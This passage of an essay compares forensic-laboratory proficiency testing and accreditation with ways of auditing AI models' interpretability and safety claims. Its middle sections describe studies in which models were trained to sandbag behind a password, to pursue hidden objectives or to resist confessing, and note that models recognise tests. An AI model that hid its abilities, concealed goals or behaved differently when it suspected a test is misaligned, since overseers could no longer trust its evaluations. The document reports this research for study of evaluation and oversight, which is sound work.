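By 2018 the target was for blind cases to equal about 5 percent of each section's monthly casework. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018 the division submitted 973 cases and analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily. Forty of the 901 were firearms "blind verifications", in which the second examiner knew about the arrangement but could not see the first examiner's conclusion. The table covers the other 861. Its last column applies the formula for studies with zero errors, assuming the cases are independent.

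| Section | Cases completed | Recognized as tests | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint development | 34 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 19% |

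The perfect record is therefore strong evidence about blood alcohol and drugs and weak evidence about DNA. The record also depends on what Houston accepts as satisfactory. A case in which the analyst develops no fingerprint on an item still passes if the analyst applied the right treatments in the right order. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, scored Houston's examiners on 376 prints from 144 blind cases. The examiners made no false positive errors, but they did make other kinds of error.

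Analysts recognized 51 of the cases as tests, about 6 percent, often from details unrelated to the science. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their weaker hand. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers, and one crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using it would put their hands. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was from a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for a correct guess and charges them a dollar for a wrong one. The quality staff use the analysts' reasons to make later tests harder to recognize.

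When an analyst's result differed from the expected one, the fault lay in how the quality division had prepared the sample. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to be pure cocaine but that the division had contaminated. A laboratory that assumed the expected result was always correct would have recorded this as the analyst's error.

The programme also exposed faults that a vendor's test would have missed. Two people overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work on a drug package, so the laboratory added a third check. An analyst who copied text messages from a phone by hand captured only parts of them, and the laboratory rewrote its procedure.

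Supplies for the blind cases cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood tubes, while the laboratory's commercial tests cost about $28,000. These figures exclude staff pay, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The programme was still running in 2025, for which Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) lists about 150 blind cases in toxicology and more than 70 in seized drugs.

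### Inconclusive answers when examiners do not know it is a test

The FBI's false positive rate for bullets rests on the assumption that examiners say "inconclusive" as readily at work as in a study. Houston's blind firearms cases help to test that assumption. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 such cases from December 2015 to June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun. They answered "inconclusive" in 225 (43 percent) of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer. The published figure is 40.3 percent because it is based on all 558 comparisons, including 29 of items unsuitable for comparison.

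| Bullets | Inconclusive in the FBI study (examiners knew) | Inconclusive in Houston (examiners did not know) |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 20% | 57% (109 of 192) |
| Different guns | 65% | 82% (59 of 72) |

Examiners in Houston were thus more cautious than those in the FBI study, which is reassuring for defendants. But the samples differed, because Houston deliberately included guns that mark bullets poorly, and each Houston answer is the joint opinion of two examiners. The data also do not show that Houston's definite answers are highly accurate. Examiners reached a definite conclusion in only 37 comparisons of items from different guns. They made no errors in those comparisons, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 8 percent.

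*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* presents Houston's programme as a way to get the error rates that courts ask for. The programme can provide those rates for Houston's laboratory, on the kinds of evidence it often submits for blind testing. A defendant in another city would need error rates from the laboratory that handled the evidence there.

### One DNA mixture, 108 laboratories

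In 2013 NIST sent 108 laboratories, nearly all of them American, the same DNA data from five invented crimes. The laboratories received electronic files instead of biological samples, so any differences in their answers had to come from interpretation. The exercise, called MIX13, was an interlaboratory study, not a proficiency test. NIST's *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* explains that such studies help participants understand where the variability in their results comes from. *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* reports the results without identifying the laboratories.

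In the fifth case, the DNA supposedly came from a ski mask found near a bank robbery. NIST had mixed equal amounts of DNA from four people whose variants overlapped so much that no location showed more than four variants. It also supplied profiles of three suspects, two of whom had contributed to the mixture. NIST had invented the third profile from variants in the mixture. Seventy-four laboratories, or 69 percent, wrongly included the third suspect as a possible contributor. Most of them also estimated what share of the population would fit the mixture equally well, and their estimates ranged from one in 9 to one in 344,000. Seven laboratories excluded the third suspect, and the rest called the comparison inconclusive.

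NIST built this case to be hard, and an innocent person would be very unlikely to have such a profile. Even so, the result shows the danger of scoring by consensus, because the seven laboratories that were right would have failed a test that used the majority's answer as the key.

Easier mixtures also produced widely different statistics. In the fourth case, which had two contributors, NIST told the laboratories which signal thresholds to use, but their statistics still varied because they had different rules for doubtful signals. At one location, a small peak could have been a second person's variant, an artefact of the chemistry, or both. Of the laboratories that worked out the second person's profile and provided their data, 19 percent dropped the location, 38 percent used a formula that allows for a missing variant, 35 percent settled on one pair of variants, and 8 percent counted several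 possible pairs.

Four laboratories each sent separate answers from 8 to 25 analysts. For the first mixture, all the analysts in one laboratory reported the same statistic, while in two others their results differed by a factor of up to ten billion. Sharing an employer and a written protocol was evidently not enough to make analysts agree.

MIX13 helped persuade American laboratories to adopt software for complex mixtures. A later reanalysis, *NIST Inter-laboratory Studies Involving DNA Mixtures (MIX13)*, found that any of four modern programs could interpret the first four cases without difficulty. MIX13 is perhaps the best argument for interlaboratory comparisons, because each laboratory presumably thought its own rules reasonable and none could have discovered the disagreement between them by working alone.

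### Measuring disagreement between teams

Organizers of proficiency tests in many fields score a numerical result with a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, which the organizer treats as correct, and σ is the standard deviation for the scheme, which reflects how much spread the organizer accepts. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one of 3 or more in either direction means the laboratory must find out what went wrong.

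Suppose five teams follow the same protocol to build a deception probe for the same model. Each team builds its probe three times, each time with a different random sample of training transcripts, and an organizer measures every probe's accuracy on a secret test set. The organizer has set σ at 3 percentage points and takes the median of the team averages, 89 percent, as the assigned value.

| Team (invented) | Accuracy of three probes | Average | Variance within the team | z-score |
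|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87, 89, 91 | 89 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 90, 91, 92 | 91 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 86, 88, 90 | 88 | 4 | −0.3 |
| D | 91, 92, 93 | 92 | 1 | 1.0 |
| E | 79, 80, 81 | 80 | 1 | −3.0 |

Team E could not have noticed its problem by itself, since its three probes agree closely. But the verdict depends on the organizer's choices. With σ at 5 points, E's z-score would be −1.8 and it would pass. The assigned value could also be misleading. If the deceptive transcripts in both the training data and the test set tended to be longer than the honest ones, four teams might have built probes that partly measure length. E might have removed the length difference from its training data and scored lower because its probe was better.

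The organizer can also separate disagreement within teams from disagreement between them:

reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

The within-team variance is the average of the five in the table, 11 / 5 = 2.2. The five team averages have a variance of 22.5, but a small part of that is noise from averaging only three probes. Subtracting 2.2 / 3 = 0.7 leaves a between-team variance of 21.8. The reproducibility variance is then 2.2 + 21.8 = 24.0, which gives a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The standard deviation within a single team is 1.5 points.

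So two probes from the same team should usually agree to within about 4 points, and two from different teams only to within about 14. A developer that reruns its own pipeline and reports the spread measures only the within-team variance, which in this example leaves out over 90 percent of the total. Five teams are too few to estimate the between-team variance precisely, but enough to show that it is large. The measurements of evaluation awareness in Anthropic's 2026 system cards each came from one developer's team, so their between-team variance is unknown.

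### Auditing games as proficiency tests

AI researchers have no regular proficiency tests, but they run similar exercises called auditing games, in which auditors look for something another team has planted in a model. Researchers call a game blind when the auditors do not know what was planted. Forensic scientists would call this an open test, because the auditors know they are being tested.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, which was encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. The exercise also had no harmless model as a control, so it could not measure false alarms.

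The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic addressed that gap in December 2025 with *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that sandbag, or hide what they can do during a test. A red team trained five models for a practice game and five for the real one. The sandbagging models performed worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, which had to improve their performance by at least 10 percentage points. The harmless models had to perform normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A referee enforced the rules. To win, the blue team of auditors had to be at least 90 percent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50 percent confident that each harmless one was, and the referee had to find the evidence clear.

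The red team won. In the first phase of the real game, after up to 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one model of five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, when they could also train the models, they got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors found the readings hard to interpret and trust. The most useful technique was training a model on one correct answer to the task. This restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model but sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so a developer could use it to remove sandbagging with more confidence than to detect it. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one auditing team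 are too few to estimate detection rates. As a design for a proficiency test, though, the game is better than the CTS tests because its answers are known by construction and someone tried hard to make it difficult.

### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

In *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues increased the number of models to 56. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, into four models, each in a different way. Half of the models learned from conversations that showed the behaviour and half from documents that described it. Each model was also trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

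The auditor in this benchmark is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates a model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A classifier counts the audit as a success if any guess is right. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. It used a second language model to write varied openings and collected the target's continuations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent. Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, average success rose from 40.2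 to 46.9 percent.

Some tools surfaced the right clue but did not help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". Agents sometimes barely used a tool, could not separate its useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. This gap, measured within one experiment, corresponds to the forensic distinction between a method and the laboratory that uses it. AuditBench keeps the same agent as examiner and varies the method, whereas a forensic proficiency test assesses a laboratory using its usual method. The low score for autoencoders in AuditBench might therefore reflect this agent's skill with them, and a human expert might do better.

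Each percentage is based on 896 audits, 16 for each of 56 models, but those audits cover only 14 behaviours trained into one base model. AuditBench also cannot measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent is told this in its instructions.

### Scoring a tool by the predictions it improves

Researchers can also test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) scored interpretability tools by whether they helped an AI agent predict what a model would do if someone edited its prompt.

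In one example, a short function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number by "max", rounds it down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had caused the problem. In the prediction test, an agent sees the original conversation and predicts whether the renaming would change the behaviour. Running the edited prompt gives the right answer, so it does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

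The team tried three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. An agent given any of these tools did no better than one that only read the conversation. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and a long automated search for better settings did not change it. The tools' output sometimes led the agent to the right answer, but about as often it misled the agent or missed the point. The output of natural language autoencoders almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, it stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases.

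This matters for the system cards, since Anthropic relied on a natural language autoencoder in September. But the test measures only one kind of usefulness. It excludes steering and activation patching, because an agent that could intervene on the model could almost run the experiment itself. A conversation may also already contain most of the clues to a prompt edit's effect, while a safety team wants to know about things that aren't in the text, such as unverbalized awareness of a test. The result is a good reason to distrust causal explanations based on readouts alone, but it is weaker evidence about whether the readouts can detect that a concept is present.

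### Two accounts of one mechanism

Interpretability has had at least one unplanned interlaboratory comparison, involving small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, given two ways of shuffling five cards, the network has to name the single shuffle that gives the same result as doing one and then the other. Chughtai and co-authors concluded in 2023 that the networks do this by multiplying matrices that represent the shuffles. In 2024, Stander and co-authors instead described a mechanism that sorts the shuffles into classes called cosets.

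*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers on group-operation networks that disagreed, though both had passed peer review and looked credible. The disagreement lasted until Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounted for both sets of observations. Each earlier paper had been partly right, but their experimental methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results directly. Wu and colleagues also put their explanation to a test it could have failed by converting it into compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy for that network.

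Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Martian, use the case to argue for shared guidelines and a platform where researchers would continuously post replications and criticism. They point out that small choices in an activation patching experiment, such as whether to measure probabilities or the raw scores behind them, can change which components appear important. Similarly, the laboratories in MIX13 reached different results because they handled a doubtful peak differently.

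The networks were tiny and their task had an exact mathematical description, yet it still took a third research project to resolve the disagreement. A disagreement about deception in a large model would be harder to settle, especially if only the developer had the weights. An organizer could have exposed the conflict sooner by giving both teams the same trained networks and asking them to predict, before any experiment, the effect of disabling a particular part.

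### Testing AI evaluators without telling them

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) proposed in November that AI evaluators be tested the way forensic examiners are. The paper is about independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that would check AI systems against stated requirements. Evaluators would take independent proficiency tests, some of them disguised as routine work where feasible. The organizations running the tests would follow ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency testing providers. Like PCAST, Kalkar and colleagues treat the validity of a method as separate from an evaluator's proficiency in using it. They acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet.

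Their proposal leaves the practical design open, and Houston's experience suggests what would be difficult. The test models would have to look real, but AuditBench's models identify themselves as "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", a fictitious product, which would give away a blind test. A convincing test would use an altered copy of a model that the evaluator expected to receive, with the usual name, documents and access. Only the developer can supply that, just as only the Houston police could supply case numbers. The organizer would also have to include unaltered models as controls, as Houston did in toxicology, where 89 of the 317 blind cases in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* were negative samples.

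The scheme would also need to keep tests from having real consequences. Houston keeps its fictitious prints out of the state and federal databases. For AI, someone would have to ensure that the altered model never reached users and that an evaluator's alarm reached a person who knew about the test before a regulator acted on it. Secrecy would be difficult in a field this small. Kalkar and colleagues note that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the staff of the companies they evaluate.

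The biggest obstacle is the number of tests needed. To show with 95 percent confidence that an evaluator misses fewer than one planted behaviour in 20, an organizer needs 59 tests in a row without a miss. If 5 percent of audits were blind tests, as in Houston, an organization that audits 20 models a year would get one blind test annually and would need 59 years.

Smaller tests would solve much of this. Interpretability teams already use tools to search large batches of transcripts, and an organizer could add transcripts with known answers to each batch, as Houston does with tubes of blood. To keep the results reasonably independent, the organizer should take a few transcripts from each of many altered models instead of many from one. Karvonen and colleagues' method could supply further questions about unplanted behaviour, at about one or two dollars per investigation. Tests of this size would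 show whether a team interprets its tools' results correctly, but not whether it would choose the right tools in a full audit, so the organizer would still need to run an occasional full-scale test.

If an AI agent does the searching, the organizer has to deceive both the agent and its human supervisors, and recent models are good at recognizing tests. The organizer could ask both to record any suspicion that they are being tested and the reason for it, with a small penalty for wrong guesses, as Houston does. A developer could try this on its own interpretability team without waiting for an accredited provider. Houston began with a batch of blood tubes in one section and added the other sections over the next three years.

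## Laboratory accreditation and who enforces it

Crime laboratories take proficiency tests largely because their accreditors require it. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits many American crime laboratories and inspects them against ISO/IEC 17025.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

Jones and Forry (2023), in *Demystifying Accreditation*, go through the standard clause by clause. A blood-alcohol test shows how the main clauses work.

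Before it receives any blood samples, the laboratory has to identify pressures that could distort its results and set up safeguards against them. A laboratory inside a police department can earn accreditation if it keeps its work separate enough from investigators and prosecutors. Jones and Forry also count a backlog of cases as a threat, because it can lead staff who do both casework and quality checks to neglect the checks.

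The laboratory keeps a training record for each analyst, including a signed authorization for each method. It writes its procedure in enough detail for any trained employee to follow. Before using the procedure on casework, the laboratory validates it with its own equipment on the kinds of samples it receives, and keeps the data. The method must be fit for its intended purpose, which largely leaves the laboratory to decide how many samples to test and how many errors to tolerate.

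The report must state the uncertainty of a measurement where it could matter. In an invented case, the instrument reads 0.082 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and the legal limit for driving is 0.08. The calibration solution contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.0012, and variation between repeat runs contributes 0.0016. Independent uncertainties combine like this:

u = √(0.0012² + 0.0016²) = 0.0020

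Doubling u gives a range, here 0.078 to 0.086, that should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. A court needs to know that the driver may have been under the limit.

While the method is in use, the laboratory keeps checking its results, for example by running samples of known alcohol content and watching for drift. If a calibration fails, the laboratory has to find the cause, decide whether to stop work, tell affected customers, and later check that the correction worked.

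The uncertainty clause has a large gap. Jones and Forry write that it does not apply to qualitative methods, so the blood analyst has to report a margin of error but a firearms examiner who declares an identification does not. ANAB's supplementary rules require examiners to explain how significant an association is, but a "qualitative statement" is enough. So the requirement is lighter for the methods whose accuracy the 2009 committee doubted most. An AI developer could use the same gap by reporting a qualitative conclusion, such as "we found no sign of deception", instead of a measurement, such as a probe's score.

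### The assessor's visit and the scope of accreditation

A laboratory typically spends six months to a year preparing its documents. The accreditor reviews them four to six weeks before the visit. On site, the assessors tour the building, interview staff, inspect training records, watch analysts work and read case files. They record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity, which the laboratory must correct. Accreditor staff who took no part in the assessment then review the file. Assessors return every year.

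In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2018), two officials of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) described how it assesses laboratories. Its assessors spent one to three days on site and picked completed cases at random. They could visit unannounced but seldom did. They almost always found nonconformities in a new applicant, but probably fewer than 10 or 20 percent of applicants failed the first time. UKAS did not assess how experts performed in court. Lorraine Turner, one of the officials, called the process "a sampling exercise" that relies on the laboratory's own systems for the rest of the year.

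Accreditation covers only the tests named in a document called the scope. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2021) for the public crime laboratory in Washington, DC, lists five disciplines. One firearms entry lists the type of test as "Physical Comparison", the items as ammunition and tools or toolmarks, and the equipment as general microscopy and visual examination. The entry sets no limit on the condition of the bullets and gives no error rate, so a judge can't tell from it how often the laboratory's comparisons are correct. According to a note, the laboratory may change its methods for a listed type of test without formally notifying ANAB, because ANAB has confirmed that the laboratory is competent to validate new ones.

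### How many laboratories are accredited

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which conducts a census of publicly funded crime laboratories every few years, found that 70 percent were accredited in 2002, 82 percent in 2009 and 88 percent in 2014. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) reported that the share reached 90 percent in 2020. Accreditation rose most among city laboratories, from 44 percent in 2002 to 82 percent in 2020.

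The National Research Council's 2009 report could not have caused most of this increase. The council cited a rate of about 81 percent for 2005, so more than half of the increase since 2002 came before the report. The figures also slightly overstate how much of the system is accredited. A laboratory counts as accredited if it holds accreditation in one discipline, even if it works in six, and the census leaves out most police identification units. In a survey of a professional association whose members tend to work in such units, only 15 percent of respondents said they were accredited.

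The census records whether laboratories are accredited but not how many mistakes they make, so it cannot show whether accredited laboratories make fewer. A fair test would send the same disguised samples to accredited and unaccredited laboratories. That would be hard to arrange now because, by Brooks's figures, about 26 of the 31 unaccredited laboratories or laboratory systems had fewer than ten employees, so any difference in results could come from size rather than accreditation.

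Accreditation and audits can miss mistakes that most laboratories make. DNA laboratories that receive federal money must meet FBI quality standards in addition to any accreditation requirements, and undergo an audit every other year. Yet most laboratories in the MIX13 study wrongly included an innocent suspect as a possible contributor to the hardest DNA mixture. Assessors check whether a laboratory follows its own validated procedure, and they are unlikely to object to a procedure that most of the profession uses.

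### The Washington laboratory

In 2011, Washington, D.C., came closer than almost anywhere else had to what the 2009 committee wanted. Partly in response to the committee's report, it passed a law that moved its crime laboratory from the police to a new Department of Forensic Sciences and required the laboratory to be accredited.

The laboratory's firearms examiners later reported that one gun had fired the cartridge cases found at two killings in 2015. An independent examiner hired by federal prosecutors concluded that two guns had been used (D.C. Office of the Attorney General, 2021). Prosecutors learned of the error in January 2020 while preparing for trial, and that spring they and the city's attorney general commissioned three outside experts to audit the firearms unit. The laboratory refused to cooperate, partly because it thought the audit would "undermine our independence", according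 to *Documents* (2021), a report by the local radio station WTOP.

ANAB renewed the laboratory's accreditation in October 2020 after inspecting the firearms unit in person (WTOP, *Embattled DC crime lab has accreditation suspended*, 2021). By then the outside auditors had written two interim reports, which they list in *Audit Team Review of SNA Report* (2022), and their final report followed in March 2021. Meanwhile, the laboratory's own reviewers recommended no further action on the prosecutors' complaint (D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences, *Addendum Report of Complaint Inquiry Review*).

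ANAB suspended the laboratory's accreditation on 2 April. Sale (2021), writing for ANAB in *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences’ ANAB Accreditation*, cited credible evidence that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information from the ANAB assessment team". She listed the auditors' final report, its source materials, and ANAB's own records from 2020 as the evidence. ANAB withdrew the accreditation a month later. The laboratory appealed, denying that it had deliberately concealed anything and alleging that the auditors had conflicts of interest, according to WTOP's *Prosecutors ‘deeply troubled’ by DC crime lab’s appeal of withdrawn accreditation* (2021).

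A consulting firm's later findings are more useful for judging accreditation than the dispute about concealment. The city hired thirteen specialists, who spent almost four months on the laboratory and reviewed about 20,000 documents. SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021) found that the prosecutors' examiner had been right about the cartridge cases and listed 33 areas in which the laboratory did not meet accreditation requirements. Ten were in the digital evidence unit, whose procedures were not based on validated methods and which had no records showing that staff had completed their required training. ANAB had accredited that unit too. An assessor can notice a missing training record even if nobody has hidden anything, so concealment does not explain the whole failure.

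Withdrawal was a severe but indiscriminate penalty that covered all five disciplines. Because the law required accreditation, it halted all of the laboratory's internal forensic work. SNA thought the biology and chemistry units could correct their faults within weeks, but they did not regain accreditation until late 2023. The fingerprint unit followed in January 2025, according to WTOP's *Another unit of DC’s long-troubled crime lab has been cleared to work* (2025). The laboratory has since regained full accreditation, according to FOX 5 DC's *DC's crime lab regains accreditations*.

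The case also complicates the 2009 committee's advice on independence. SNA thought the laboratory's leaders might have mistaken independence for not having to answer to the people who used their results. But the Office of the D.C. Auditor's *D.C.'s Forensics Lab Fails to Achieve Independence* (2022) partly blamed the prosecutors for acting outside the oversight system the law had set up. Both criticisms can be right. The prosecutors had a stake in the evidence, and they also paid for a second opinion.

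### The Colorado analyst

The Colorado Bureau of Investigation announced in 2024 that one of its most experienced DNA analysts had deleted and altered data over many years, in some cases hiding signs that a test had gone wrong. The bureau did not find that she had invented DNA matches. It eventually identified problems in more than 1,000 cases between 1994 and 2023, even though its laboratory was accredited. Colleagues had questioned her work in 2014 and 2018, but the problem was exposed only in September 2023, when an intern's research project turned up missing data in one of her cases.

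So many cases were affected that assessors picking files at random could well have opened one. But a file can look complete after someone has deleted a troublesome result, and assessors would find the gap only by comparing the file with the instrument's original data. The National Research Council warned in 2009 that accreditation "cannot guard against those who intentionally disobey or ignore requirements". Turner told Parliament much the same about skilled people who hide what they have done.

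### The case for accreditation as a record of errors

Accreditors reasonably reply that accreditation makes mistakes easier to trace and repair. An accredited laboratory must keep both its original and amended records, complete enough for a second person to interpret the data. If a balance turns out to be faulty, the laboratory can look up when it last passed a check and reopen every case since. Turner said the organizations accredited longest tend to report the most incidents, because they are used to finding and reporting them.

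A count of reported incidents is therefore a poor measure of quality, because a laboratory that reports no errors may be excellent or may never have looked for them. In Colorado, the bureau could go back through decades of cases only because the original data had survived along with the final reports. But those data had been available for years before an intern had a reason to read them. Laboratories need both an archive of original data and someone whose job is to compare reports with it.

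AI developers could adopt this part of the system quickly. If a developer finds that a probe was badly calibrated, it should be able to list every safety claim that relied on that probe. To do this, it would need to store the probe, threshold, transcripts and model version for each published result.

### The dispute over accrediting opinions

Jurors usually hear an expert's opinion about what a measurement means, not just the measurement. Katherine Monnery of UKAS told Parliament in 2018 that UKAS accreditation covered direct interpretations, such as whether a mark came from a certain person's finger, but not opinions about how the mark got there.

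In 2025 the European association of accreditation bodies (EA) issued EA-4/23, guidance on how to assess opinions and interpretations under ISO/IEC 17025. Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues objected in *A response to EA-4/23 INF:2025* (2025) that laboratories following the guidance would provide "misleading statements" to courts. Its 57 authors include John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, and Max Houck, who ran the Washington laboratory until 2015. Several had also signed the 2017 papers in favour of likelihood ratios.

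The number of signatories does not prove them right, and accreditors have a reason to cover opinions, since a certificate that covers only the laboratory examination leaves out the statement that may convict someone. But an assessor cannot judge whether a laboratory forms opinions well without some idea of what makes an opinion good. When scientists disagree about that, accreditors who issue guidance on it effectively choose a side for every laboratory they inspect. ISO/IEC 17025 does not settle the disagreement, because it is a general standard that also applies to laboratories testing concrete.

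Interpretability has a worse version of the same problem. An assessor could check that a developer ran a probe as its protocol required, but would have no agreed rule for checking a claim about what the model is aware of. For now, accreditation could reasonably cover the measurement and exclude such claims, provided the certificate made the exclusion obvious.

### Voluntary and compulsory accreditation

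No national law requires American crime laboratories to seek accreditation. A few states and Washington, D.C., do, and federal funding and the national DNA database give DNA laboratories strong incentives to seek it. Elsewhere, a laboratory that loses its accreditation can in principle keep operating, and a judge decides whether to admit its evidence.

England and Wales began with a similar arrangement. They had a Forensic Science Regulator with a published code, but in 2018 the Regulator had no part in accreditation decisions. UKAS's main penalties were to suspend or withdraw accreditation and publish the fact, and it could not stop an unaccredited provider from giving evidence. An expert who no longer met the code had to say so, which might lead a court to ask questions. Monnery said that five years earlier nobody might have asked whether a laboratory was accredited.

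The UK Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021, and a statutory code under it took effect in October 2023. The code lists the forensic activities it covers and requires accreditation for many of them. The Regulator can investigate a provider, order it to correct a fault or stop an activity, and ask a court to enforce the order. Breaking the code does not automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take the breach into account.

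The English system is better designed because the Regulator can stop bad work whether or not the provider wants to keep its accreditation. It also divides responsibility among UKAS, which inspects, the Regulator, which enforces, and judges, who decide what to admit. It might not have caught the Colorado analyst sooner, since it still relies on brief inspections of organizations that mostly report their own errors.

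The United States already has a compulsory system for medical laboratories, which the National Research Council held up as a model. When the council wrote, the federal government regulated about 189,000 medical laboratories under a 1988 law. Inspectors visited every two years, the government published an annual list of laboratories it had sanctioned, and an intentional violation could lead to prison. A medical laboratory also needs its certificate to receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Since the country had already written this law, the main obstacle to a similar one for crime laboratories was political.

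### The 2026 laws on AI evaluators

American states have begun to create something like accreditation for the people who check AI systems, through laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Kalkar and colleagues summarize the main laws.

| State law | Date | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | The state may select up to five IVOs for a pilot, to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets |
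| Illinois SB 315 | Law from July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Organizations can earn official designation as IVOs by showing expertise, independence and documented methods |

California will approve evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Illinois requires large developers to be audited, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the auditors only as "qualified professionals". A state that combined the two rules would require a check by an approved body, as the medical laboratory law does. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would do this nationally by requiring an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce.

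None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues describe mentions interpretability methods. California's requirement to document methods comes closest, and an evaluator that used probes could presumably meet it. But the bloodstain standards showed that documentation is easy to supply.

A designation also applies to a whole organization, which might be excellent at testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks but have no experience of reading activations. In forensic science, the scope of accreditation exists to prevent a laboratory's skill in one kind of test from making its other tests seem credible. Kalkar and colleagues want similar limits on each finding, so that it applies only to a stated version, use and set of conditions. California could go further and list the types of test for which it has approved each IVO.

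### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they can justify. At the lowest level, which the paper equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they get more access to private information and also examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the top two technically and organizationally unfeasible for now.

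The proposal bears on interpretability because auditors may need information about the model's internals. But the levels mainly grade access, breadth and reliance on the company's word. An auditor with complete access to a model's activations could still read them with an unvalidated probe. A level therefore needs to come with a list of the tools used and their error rates, just as a laboratory's certificate needs a scope.

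Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Forensic science has a version of this, since ANAB must itself follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, to keep its international recognition. That standard obliged ANAB to begin withdrawing the Washington laboratory's accreditation once it had evidence of fraud, but did not help ANAB find that evidence.

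In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies, with employee-like privileges and access to models before release. This could solve a weakness of forensic accreditation. An assessor who visits for three days sees prepared documents and a few case files, while an embedded evaluator can watch researchers choose a threshold or drop an inconvenient result. Kalkar and colleagues are sceptical, citing limits on information and time that could weaken the results, and disputes over whether evaluators may publish their findings.

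Evaluators also find it harder to be independent when the companies they evaluate pay them. Crime laboratories pay the body that inspects them too, but ANAB can afford to lose a customer because there are hundreds of accredited forensic providers. An evaluator of frontier models has perhaps a dozen possible clients, and losing one could cost it a large part of its income. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

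### A sample scope entry for a probe

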